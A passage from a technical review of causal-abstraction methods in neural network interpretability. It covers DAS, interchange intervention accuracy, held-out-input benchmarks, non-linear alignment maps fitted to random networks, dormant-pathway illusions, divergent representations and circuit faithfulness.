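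Part of the reason was the models available in 2023. Wu and colleagues tried mathematics, logic, question answering and code on several models and mostly struggled to find tasks with an intermediate step that the models could do well. (The price task has since served in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), which uses internal variables to predict whether a model's answer is correct.)

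### Unseen entities and unseen templates

Later benchmarks made held-out inputs a standard part of the test. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, use facts about entities, such as a city's continent and language. Swapping the continent from Tokyo into Paris should make the model place Paris in Asia, but the model should still answer that people in Paris speak French. The score is the average of two rates: how often the chosen attribute changes correctly, and how often the other attributes stay the same. The researchers fit each map on half of the entities or half of the prompt templates and test it on a quarter that it has not seen. Their results for the language model Llama2-7B include:

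| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen templates |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Multi-task DAS is a version of DAS whose loss also penalizes changes to the other attributes. Even its scores are modest, since a swap that did nothing would score about 50% by leaving the other attributes undisturbed. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Huang and colleagues report the layer that did best on the test data. They don't list scores on the training entities alongside these, so the size of any drop is unclear.

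RAVEL contains one clear failure of transfer. In early layers, intervening on the subspaces that multi-task DAS found rarely changed the chosen attribute as it should for unseen entities. For the country of a city, the success rate became fairly high only from layer 8. A likely explanation is that early states mostly encode the letters or tokens of a name, so a map fitted there captures particular cities rather than a general "country" variable.

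*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes part of RAVEL in a wider benchmark. With DAS at its best layer, IIA was 91–100% across three models for the position of the right answer in simple multiple-choice questions, and 64–85% across two models for the continent, country and language of a city. For the carried digit in two-digit addition, it was 65% in Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B, which Mueller and colleagues consider no better than chance. They suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

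MIB keeps separate training and test data for every task, but the test examples are not necessarily different in kind from the training examples. The clearest shift is in indirect object identification (IOI), where the private test set uses names and objects absent from the public data. However, MIB scores IOI by the error in predicting the model's preference between the two names, so it gives no IIA for that shift.

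Both benchmarks also remove inputs that the model gets wrong. This makes sense if the aim is to explain how a model succeeds, but it excludes the kind of input on which Alpaca's IIA fell most. A high score on RAVEL or MIB therefore applies only to unseen inputs that the model gets right.

Since then, methods have improved more than the range of shifts tested has widened. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used MIB, found substantial gains from non-linear maps. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, speed up the search for the right part of the network. Their method makes swaps at many candidate places and records how each swap changes the output. It does the same for the variables of the high-level model, then matches variables to places with similar effects. The result can serve as an alignment map or narrow down where to apply DAS.

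| Task | PLOT alone | DAS guided by PLOT | Full DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two 4-bit numbers | 0.936 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Multiple choice (Gemma-2 2B) | 0.861 | 0.875 | 0.896 |

Chang and colleagues measured these IIAs on pairs they had not used for fitting or calibration. On the multiple-choice task, guided DAS took 25 minutes and full DAS took 510. Faster searches make it more practical to refit a map on shifted inputs and check whether a variable has moved. But the test pairs come from the same tasks as the fitting pairs, and Chang and colleagues claim support for a map only on the pairs they evaluated.

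*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) tests a larger shift. The researchers fit DAS on several kinds of English sentence in which a phrase appears away from its usual place, as in many questions. They then test the learned direction on a kind they left out. They measure how much more likely the expected word becomes after a swap, which is a different measure from IIA.

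A learned direction that works on new inputs can still exaggerate what the network does. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared DAS with copying the whole state from the source, which involves no learning. The comparison used the last state before the output, in 1,168 combinations of model and task. The single direction DAS learned typically moved the answer 2.34 times as far as copying the whole state did.

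The excess came mostly from the usual DAS loss, which keeps falling as the effect grows. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state, the typical difference was only 3%. They measured nearly all of these effects on pairs not used to train DAS, so testing on held-out pairs does not remove the excess. IIA can also miss the excess, because it counts a swap that barely produces the predicted answer the same as one that overshoots.

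## Untrained networks that score 100 per cent

In the Alpaca experiments, the alignment map could only rotate the network's internal state before a swap, but the definition of a causal abstraction allows any invertible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Denis Sutter and colleagues, proves that with this much freedom and a few further assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. Sutter and colleagues also found maps that reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

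### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns one network, one algorithm and a fixed set of inputs. It has five assumptions:

- One can number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. All finite strings of text meet this condition.
- Distinct inputs have distinct internal states at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- The later layers can reach every output. At each layer, and for each output, there is some internal state that makes the network choose that output without a tie.
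- The algorithm fits into the network. Each of its variables gets a neuron in the right order, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
- The network and the algorithm give the same output on every input in the set.

If all five hold, some alignment map makes the algorithm an exact abstraction of the network for every swap between inputs in the set. This includes chains of swaps, in which the source run itself contains a swap. IIA on these inputs is then 100%, whatever the algorithm's intermediate variables are.

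Sutter and colleagues give reasons to think that real networks nearly meet these conditions. They prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the usual design of a language model) with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different internal states. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same internal state. The assumption that a network can produce every output does not always hold for models with large vocabularies, although this failure seems to be rare in practice.

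### How the predictions get into the map

The proof is easier to follow with an example. Take the network that adds three numbers, and this contrived algorithm for the same task:

`V  =  first − third`

`output  =  V + second + 2 × third`

The output is always the correct sum, but there is no reason to think that the network computes V. For the base [1, 3, 5], V is −4, and for the source [4, 5, 6], it is −2. If a swap copies V from the source, the algorithm predicts −2 + 3 + 10 = 11. The proof constructs a map under which the network outputs 11 as well:

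1. Give each internal state that occurs on the inputs a code made of several numbers, each of which identifies the state by itself. This is possible because a line has uncountably many points, while the states form a numbered list.
2. Let the first number of the code stand for V. It identifies the state, the state identifies the input, and the input determines V.
3. Carry out the swap by replacing the first number. The new code has a first number from [4, 5, 6] and the rest from [1, 3, 5]. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map is still free to translate it into any unused state.
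4. Translate it into a state from which the network outputs 11, such as one very close to the state for [1, 3, 7].

Step 4 works for every swap. Small changes to a state don't change the output, so uncountably many states lead to each output, and the map has used only countably many of them. The map can therefore send each mixture to a different unused state and remain invertible.

The map now includes the algorithm's prediction for each swap. The network only has to turn a state that leads to 11 into the output 11, which it could already do. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network a high-level variable is represented. In this example, the network may never use V.

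The construction also depends on knowing the inputs in advance. For states that no listed input or swap produces, the proof mostly leaves the map as the identity, which is unrelated to V. A swap that involves a new input could therefore have any result. (If the set contains every finite string, there are no new inputs, but building the map then requires the algorithm's answer for every possible pair of prompts.) Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on inputs it wasn't fitted to.

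### Maps fitted to a random network

To find out what one can learn in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated the first experiment with distributed alignment search (DAS). The task, called hierarchical equality, is to determine, given two pairs of objects, whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Each object is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The network has three layers of 16 neurons and is right more than 99% of the time.

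They compared rotations with a more flexible kind of map called a reversible residual network (RevNet), a small neural network whose layers can be undone exactly. They fitted each map on 1.28 million swaps and measured IIA on 10,000 others.

With rotations, IIA dropped in the third layer for the algorithms that compute whether one or both pairs match, as it had in the original experiment. With a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was almost perfect in all three layers of the network. The apparent evidence that the network compares the objects early and then merges the results therefore depended on using rotations.

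The same approach worked on networks with random weights. In the first layer, the most complex maps had an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. These networks don't meet the theorem's last assumption, that the network solves the task, so the result shows that flexible maps can fit even when that assumption fails.

The map probably achieved this score by learning to compare objects itself. A random network still carries the information in its input, in scrambled form, and a million examples may be enough to learn to unscramble and compare it. Memorising the fitting examples can't explain the score, because the objects are lists of random numbers and practically every object in the test set was new to the map. If the comparison does happen in the map, testing on fresh inputs from the fitting distribution would not reveal it.

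The maps failed to fit one algorithm, which stores the first object until the end. Its IIA on the trained network stayed at around 50% even with the RevNet. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the map on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on those swaps. With 1.28 million, it never exceeded 55%, even on the swaps used for fitting. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, so the RevNet was probably too small to represent it.

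The distances between internal states may explain why this algorithm is so hard to fit. By the third layer, the closest states of inputs that agree on whether each pair matches are about 45 times closer together than the closest states of inputs that disagree. In the raw inputs, the ratio is about 2. The network still keeps the identity of the first object in principle, but the differences that encode it are so small that they are nearly impossible to use. A map can memorise these differences for 1,000 examples, but apparently not for a million.

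### Networks whose algorithm is known

These experiments leave open which algorithm the trained network really uses. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained networks to run a particular algorithm, by using its predictions after swaps as training targets. Each input had three pairs of objects. With a, b and c for whether the first, second and third pair match, there were two algorithms:

`And-Or-And:  (a and b) or (b and c)`

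`And-Or:  b and (a or c)`

The two algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate variables differ. The first computes "a and b" and "b and c", while the second computes "b" and "a or c".

With rotations, the two algorithms had different interchange intervention accuracies (IIA). In the second layer of a network trained to run And-Or-And, And-Or-And had a perfect IIA and And-Or had about 0.75. In a network trained to run And-Or, And-Or had a perfect IIA and And-Or-And had about 0.65. With RevNets, these differences almost completely disappeared.

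This is the clearest evidence that too much flexibility makes IIA less useful. The correct answer was known, and the restricted map found it, but the flexible map gave both algorithms about the same score. However, the test favours simple maps because the training placed the variables directly in separate groups of neurons, a constraint that ordinary training does not impose.

### Names the map had seen, and names it had not

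For language models, Sutter and colleagues used the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the second name is repeated, so the order is ABBA and the answer is the first name, Mary. If Mary gave the apple, the order would be ABAB and the answer would be John. Copying the variable from an ABAB sentence into an ABBA sentence should therefore change the answer from Mary to John.

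The models came from the Pythia family and had between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. Non-linear maps still fitted the algorithm to models of every size, and did so perfectly when the weights were random. The two smallest models had lower IIA after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late in training, the internal states of these models become too similar for the map to extract the necessary information.

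In the largest model, the map needed for a high IIA became simpler as training progressed. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| RevNet with 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including with random weights |
| RevNet with 4 layers | Near-perfect, except for a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet with 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
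| Rotation | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

The scores in the first row are useless for finding out whether the model has learned the task, but the table as a whole is informative. Training seems to make the order of the names easier to extract, so that a simpler map is enough. A researcher who reports IIA for maps of several sizes can see this, while one who reports only the best score cannot. (The pattern mostly held when they repeated a shorter version on five other training runs of the same model. In one run the model never learned the task, and in another no map reached a high IIA, perhaps because the fitting went badly.)

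The fitting and test sets in these experiments shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues then repeated the test on the largest model with no names shared between the sets. Even complex maps now failed on the model with random weights, but on the trained model the non-linear map was still perfect and the rotation was reasonably good.

The perfect score on the random model therefore depended on familiar names. It is unclear why the map failed on new names but not on new objects in the equality task. The reason may be that the objects fill a continuous range, so a rule learned from a million of them also applies to those in between. A name's starting representation in a random model is arbitrary, so what the map learns about "Mary" doesn't help with a new name. If so, how serious a test held-out inputs provide depends on how well the map could generalise to them without help from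 the network.

Sutter and colleagues did not test the maps on unseen sentence templates. A map that works with new names may still depend on where the names appear in the sentence, so even the trained model's result is evidence of generalisation only to new names.

### A child who moves from faces to arrows

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 made similar arguments, now called triviality arguments. They argued that if running a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational states, almost anything runs almost any computation. A common reply was that the mapping must also respect causes and effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that this reply doesn't work against the theorem, because the theorem's maps get the effects of every permitted intervention right.

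They accept the consequence. In their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it under some invertible map, and they allow any such map. They argue that a causal explanation should let us work out what would happen if something were different, and should make control possible. An unrestricted map does both for the inputs it covers. In the adding example, writing the mixed state into the network makes it output 11.

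But they don't think every true claim of implementation is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the system does on new inputs or after further training. The map in the adding example can't predict anything new, because whoever built it already had to know that the answer for that swap was 11.

The difference is easier to see in Geiger, Harding and Icard's example of the child who compares shapes and faces. Suppose A1 and A2 are the shapes, with 1 for a diamond and 0 for a square, and A3 and A4 are the faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. The function same() gives 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis is that the child does this:

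`B1  =  same(A1, A2)`

`B2  =  same(A3, A4)`

`answer  =  same(B1, B2)`

For two diamonds, one with a smile and one with a frown, B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and the answer is no. If arrows pointing up and down replace the faces, and the child can tell the directions apart, up can become 1 and down can become 0. Everything after that works as before, so the hypothesis predicts that the child will succeed with arrows without relearning the task.

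Their paper also describes a different system, which computes whether the shapes match and, separately, computes the whole answer in one step:

`D1  =  same(A1, A2)`

`D2  =  the answer for A1, A2, A3 and A4 together`

`answer  =  D2`

This system has no variable for whether the faces match, but one can define it as B2 = same(D1, D2). With this translation, the first algorithm is a causal abstraction of the second system. But the interventions become awkward. Setting B1 to 1 requires both setting D1 to 1 and replacing the rule for D2 with one that depends only on the faces.

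Suppose a second child works like this and has memorised D2 for all 16 combinations of shapes and faces. On those combinations, both children give the same answers and implement the first algorithm in the permissive sense. When the children are shown arrows, the first succeeds, but the second has memorised nothing about arrows and can only guess. The claim that the child judges whether two things are the same explains the first child's behaviour well, because it correctly predicts the result with arrows, but it wrongly predicts that the second child will succeed too.

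The example requires that the child can already tell up from down. Otherwise, a failure could mean only that the child didn't recognise the arrows, and it wouldn't be evidence about B2. Similarly, if a map fails on new names, the language model may have stored the names differently while still tracking their order. In the Pythia experiment, this is less of a worry because the trained model succeeded with the same new names.

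Geiger, Harding and Icard also say that the maps in the theorem were strikingly difficult to learn, even with RevNets. This is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but the other equality algorithms and the IOI algorithm reached near-perfect scores, so researchers can't rely on misleading maps being hard to learn. Their demand for new predictions is a better reply, because the random Pythia model failed that test when the names changed.

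### Whether linear maps are the right restriction

An obvious response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. A rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 angles, far too few to store separate answers for a million swaps. Rotations also distinguished the two known algorithms, and on Pythia the IIA they achieved rose and fell with the model's ability. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear function can extract, and cite work by Huang and colleagues in which linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered prompts.

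Some networks do store variables non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol in the direction of an internal state and the symbol's position in the state's size. A rotation cannot separate direction from size, so a low IIA would wrongly suggest that the variables were missing. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But evidence of such storage is hard to collect, because a non-linear map can raise IIA whether or not the network contains the variable.

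Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. The wrong map in the two-input puzzle was linear, since it only read off three variables. On Pythia, the rotation sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that even a rotation may partly learn the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which a linear map can link causally unrelated features so that they imitate the hypothesised variable, and shows experimentally that some linear maps do this. A more flexible map, which combines a rotation with a further linear step, could even make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends more flexible maps on difficult tasks when simple ones fail, since the real variable may be stored non-linearly.

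A stricter limit on the map makes false discoveries less likely, but it also makes real variables easier to miss. Sutter and colleagues compare this with an older debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's internal states. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed remedies such as measuring how much a probe can memorise or penalising probes that take a long description to specify, but none became the accepted solution. Sutter and colleagues say their results make them lean towards linear maps, but they can't justify this formally and recommend deciding case by case.

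The test with separate names is a more direct way to choose a map. One could fit maps of several sizes on one set of names, score them on another, and repeat the procedure on a random copy of the model as a control. On Pythia, this would correctly reject every map for the random model. For the trained model, it would favour the non-linear map, which was perfect on the new names, over the rotation, which was only reasonably good. A rule of always preferring linear maps would have selected the rotation.

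The control shows that the non-linear map couldn't produce a high score on new names from random weights alone. But the trained model contains much more for a map to work with, such as ways of copying a name from earlier in the sentence, and a flexible map might combine these into a variable that the model never uses. Testing on a further shift, such as new sentence templates, could expose such a map if the combination depended on the old wording.

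## Interventions that create internal states no input produces

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depends on both the distribution of inputs and the distribution of internal states that the swaps create. Each of these states mixes coordinates from two runs, and there may be no input that produces it. A rotation can therefore reach a high IIA through a part of the network that ordinary inputs do not activate, even though it has too few angles to memorise answers to a million swaps.

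Suppose that, over all real inputs, two coordinates of the network's state fill a disc of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. A swap that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other creates (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that if the states that real inputs produce form a shape without dents or gaps, every swap stays inside it only if the shape is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. In such a box, every value of one coordinate already occurs with every value of the others.

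### A direction that works although the network never uses it

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how mixing the internal states from a base input and a source input can mislead. A swap along one direction of the internal state changes the output as predicted only if the two states differ along that direction and moving along it can affect the output. These two properties can come from unrelated parts of the state.

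Take a state with two coordinates. The first is 1 when some variable is true and −1 when it is false, but later layers ignore it, so it is causally disconnected. The second can change the output, but it is dormant, meaning here that it is 0 on every input. Swapping the first coordinate has no effect because nothing reads it, and swapping the second only replaces 0 with 0. Now swap along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2, with (−1, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source:

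`base along v  =  −1/√2`

`source along v  =  1/√2`

`new state  =  (−1, 0)  +  (2/√2) · (1, 1)/√2  =  (−1, 0) + (1, 1)  =  (0, 1)`

The second coordinate is now 1, which no input produces, and the output changes as if the variable had changed. Copying the source's whole state would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of the two directions has the largest effect, so a method that optimizes for large effects, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), may well find that mixture.

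They also give a complete network with this problem. It copies its input x to the output through three hidden units:

`(h1, h2, h3)  =  (x, 0, x)`

`output  =  2·h2 + h3`

With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along the diagonal of h1 and h2 gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Both maps have an IIA of 100%, although only h3 transmits the input to the output in ordinary runs. Swapping h3, the correct intervention, also creates a state that no input produces, since h1 and h3 are equal on every input. This is harmless because the output doesn't depend on h1.

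### Name order in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the language model GPT-2 Small, on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Certain components in layers 7 and 8 write the order of the two names into the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and components from layer 9 onwards read it. The MLP of layer 8, a block that processes each token separately, lies between them, and earlier research had found that it contributes almost nothing to the task. Its state has 3,072 coordinates but its output has 768, so the state can change along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the output.

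The researchers used DAS to find one direction for name order in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's log-odds preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference on average, and a larger one reverses it.

| What the swap replaced | MLP: reduction | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: answers flipped |
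|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole state | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

(The residual stream has no fully disconnected direction, so for it they removed the part that the main name-reading components ignore.)

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that provably does nothing by itself, and copying the whole state slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps work. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that swapping the direction in the residual stream also has a larger effect than swapping the whole state, so a larger effect alone doesn't show that a swap has activated a dormant pathway.

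Makelov and colleagues also gave the MLP random weights and added to the real layer's output only the change that the swap caused. DAS then found a direction with an even stronger effect. The direction therefore depends more on the MLP's position in the network than on what it has learned, and Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components.

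All these scores come from names, objects, places and a sentence template that DAS had not seen. Held-out inputs of this kind don't expose the problem, because the disconnected part of the direction still tracks name order on them.

### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), five of whom worked on the Alpaca study, objected to the word "illusion". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* describes the effect as a fact about how networks spread information over many units.

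Their main argument concerns the test that removes the disconnected part of a direction. They apply it to h3 in the three-unit network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and a remainder of (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the unit that carries the signal.

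However, this result depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. The formula for a swap assumes a direction of length 1, and if the remainder is rescaled to that length, the output is 5 and h3 passes, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make h3 look worse. The diagonal then passes too, because the network has a single output, only one direction affects it, and both remainders lie along that direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the two maps in this network, which supports a weaker version of the objection.

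Wu and colleagues also consider an IIA of 4.2% a failure to find anything, compared with about 85% in Alpaca. They note that the log-odds measure can fall by half when the probability of the right name drops only from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter without flipping the answer. Both points are reasonable, but the objection is important for IIA because the dormant pathway added only about four points in this experiment. With 100 dimensions instead of one, it added 13.

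A second experiment tried to make a larger model, GPT-2 XL, give false answers to factual questions, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The swaps often succeeded, and the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it may only encode "return the source's answer". This criticism is fair if the experiment is taken as evidence about a general variable.

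In their reply, Wu and colleagues agree that the effect will be common in MLPs and that several different abstractions can fit the three-unit network. In their IOI experiment, IIA was 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and they conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. Makelov and colleagues admit that the distinction in the three-unit network is artificial, since rotating its hidden layer makes the diagonal look like the real carrier. They also can't rule out that the MLP of layer 8 contains two real signals that normally cancel out, but they think this is unlikely to be true of every MLP in such a position.

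The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts. (The bibliography of *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) lists Geiger, a co-author of the reply, as an author of the illusion paper's 2024 conference version.) Makelov and colleagues have the better case for explaining what a network does on ordinary inputs, because a pathway that is inactive on all of them plays no part in the explanation. The reply holds that interchange interventions operate on states that inputs can produce. Inputs do produce the base and source states, but no input produces the mixture (3, 2, 1).

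### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues measured how far interventions move a model from its natural states. They tested three methods: Boundless DAS on the Alpaca price task, adding the average difference between two groups of states, and rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, which describes a state as a combination of a few learned features. For each method, they compared the altered states with natural ones using the Earth Mover's Distance, roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. All three methods produced states farther from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

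Divergence from natural states is harmless if it makes no difference to the claim under test, for example when it lies along directions that don't affect later layers. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is inactive on natural states but affects the output after the intervention. Divergence that is harmless to a claim about the output can still be harmful to a claim about the layers in between.

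In their example, a small network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. The third unit is

`unit 3  =  max(0, a + b − c − d)`

where a, b, c and d are the coordinates of the previous layer. This unit is 0 on all four natural states. Adding the average difference between the classes turns the class-B state (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Unit 3 then becomes 0.5 while the other two stay at 0, so the network answers A for a reason that never applies to a real class-A input. For the other class-B state, the same intervention works through unit 1, which real class-A inputs do use. The output is A in both cases, so accuracy can't distinguish them.

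The hidden pathway can also cause an error later. Grant and colleagues add a class C, whose score is unit 3 plus a context value minus 1. After the first intervention, the network still answers A if the context value is below 0.75, but answers C if it is above 0.75. Without the intervention, the network never answers C when the context value is below 1. Testing the intervention only in contexts below 0.75 would miss this error.

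Grant and colleagues leave open how to recognise pernicious divergence in general. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which swaps in a real network succeed for the right reason, so there are no known cases to test a detector on. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a swap along one direction never moves the state further than copying the whole source state would, so the size of the change is a poor guide to whether the divergence is pernicious. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) labels a patch pernicious if it lands far from a component's usual states and has more than a small effect on the output. But a correct swap should also have a large effect, so this rule will mislabel some good swaps.

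### Training the map to stay near natural states

One remedy is to change what the map learns. Grant and colleagues add a penalty called the counterfactual latent (CL) loss to the usual DAS loss. Its target is the average of natural states in which the variables already have the values that the swap should produce:

`CL loss  =  ½ · |new state − target|²  −  ½ · cosine(new state, target)`

`total loss  =  ε · CL loss  +  DAS loss`

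The cosine measures how closely the two states point in the same direction, and ε sets the weight of the penalty. On the Alpaca price task, small values of ε reduced the EMD without lowering IIA. The task's data contained few exact targets, so the researchers had to generate inputs to supply them.

A second version applies the penalty only to the subspaces that stand for variables, and it can replace the DAS loss entirely. On artificial data with ten classes, two meaningful coordinates and 16 coordinates of noise, it reduced the EMD from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA was above 99% with either loss. When maps were fitted on four closely spaced classes and tested on four widely spaced ones, and the other way round, those trained with the CL loss did better on the new classes.

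Across 30 maps, those with a higher EMD in training tended to have a lower IIA on new classes, and EMD accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA. The effect was modest, with IIA falling by about 3.4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in EMD. The maps were also trained with three different losses, so something other than divergence may explain part of the difference. The evidence is encouraging but comes from a very simple setting, and Grant and colleagues warn that smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely without ruling them out.

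*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method for finding subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible. Their values should then combine fairly freely without creating states that no input produces. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where information can't bypass the patched state as easily, and checking a direction's role with evidence other than its effect on the output.

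### Dormant pathways and shifted inputs

A pathway that only swaps activate can inflate IIA on the fitting inputs, and IIA can then fall on new inputs even though the network still solves the task in the same way. In the two-coordinate example, the diagonal swap works only while the disconnected coordinate tracks the variable. The network doesn't use that coordinate, so if it stopped tracking the variable on new inputs, IIA would fall without any effect on accuracy. In the context example, the swap works for contexts below 0.75 but fails for contexts between 0.75 and 1, although the network handles ordinary inputs the same way in both ranges.

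New inputs can also activate a dormant pathway without any swap. Makelov and colleagues define "dormant" relative to a distribution of inputs, so a direction that is dormant on the fitting inputs may be active on others. Suppose the three-unit network has a second input z that feeds h2, and z is 0 on every fitting input:

`(h1, h2, h3)  =  (x, z, x)`

`output  =  x + 2z`

On the fitting inputs, "copy x" describes the network perfectly, and swapping h3 gives an IIA of 100%. If z is 1 on a new input, the network outputs 3 when x is 1. Swapping in an h3 value of 5 then gives 7, while the high-level model predicts 5. This time the map correctly identified the unit that carries x, but the high-level model left out z, which had never affected the output on the fitting inputs.

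No swap of h3 on the fitting inputs could have revealed this, because h2 is 0 on all of them. The misleading diagonal swap does show that h2 can change the output, so Wu and colleagues' view that such effects are evidence of latent causal structure is useful here. But the swap can't show whether any real input will activate h2. In the original three-unit network none can, because the weight from the input to h2 is zero. In a language model, researchers would have to look for inputs that move the state along the dormant direction.

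## Circuits and simplified models tested on variants of their own task

The misleading swaps along dormant directions added something to a network's state that ordinary runs don't contain. Researchers studying circuits instead remove most of a network's connections and check whether the rest can still do a task. They usually find a circuit with prompts from a few templates, so even rewording the task tests the circuit on slightly different inputs.

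### How faithfulness differs from IIA

To score a circuit, researchers keep its connections and ablate all the others, which means replacing the signals they carry with an average, for example, or with signals from an altered prompt. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, calculate faithfulness as

`faithfulness(C)  =  ( m(C) − m(∅) )  /  ( m(G) − m(∅) )`

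Here G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every connection ablated. The function m is the average logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a wrong one. If m is 3.0 for the full model, 1.0 for the fully ablated model and 2.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 1.6/2.0, or 0.8.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares the network with a high-level model, whereas faithfulness compares it with a reduced version of itself. Because faithfulness involves no algorithm, a circuit can be perfectly faithful even if everyone misunderstands what it computes. Faithfulness can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, unlike a share of successes. It exceeds 1 when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and it is negative when the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model.

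As in causal scrubbing, the formula averages before it compares, so errors can cancel out. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 2 on each of two prompts, the circuit has 4 on one and 0 on the other, and the ablated model has 0 on both. Faithfulness is then 1, although the circuit misrepresents the model on both prompts. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, avoid this by comparing the two prompt by prompt. With s for the score on one prompt and D for the task's dataset, one version of their measure is

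`F(C)  =  E over (x, y) from D of  | s(G(x), y) − s(C(x), y) |`

This is a distance, so lower is better. In the example it is 2. Both measures are averages over D, so they depend on the choice of prompts, just as IIA depends on the choice of pairs.

### The IOI circuit and a second Mary

The best-known circuit is the one for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small. It has 110 connections between 26 attention heads, which are components that copy information from one word's position to another's. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who discovered it, describe its algorithm as finding all the names in the sentence, removing every name that occurs more than once, and outputting the name that remains. In the sentence about Mary, John and the apple, this leaves Mary.

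Several groups of heads carry out these steps. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. The S-inhibition heads use this signal to turn attention away from John, and the name mover heads then copy the other name to the output.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the circuit on two kinds of prompt on which this algorithm should fail. DoubleIO prompts insert a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before the clause in which John gives something. Both names then occur twice, so the algorithm removes both and has no name left to output. TripleIO prompts add another sentence about Mary. Taken literally, the three steps again leave no name, while a version that suppresses the most frequent name would wrongly output John.

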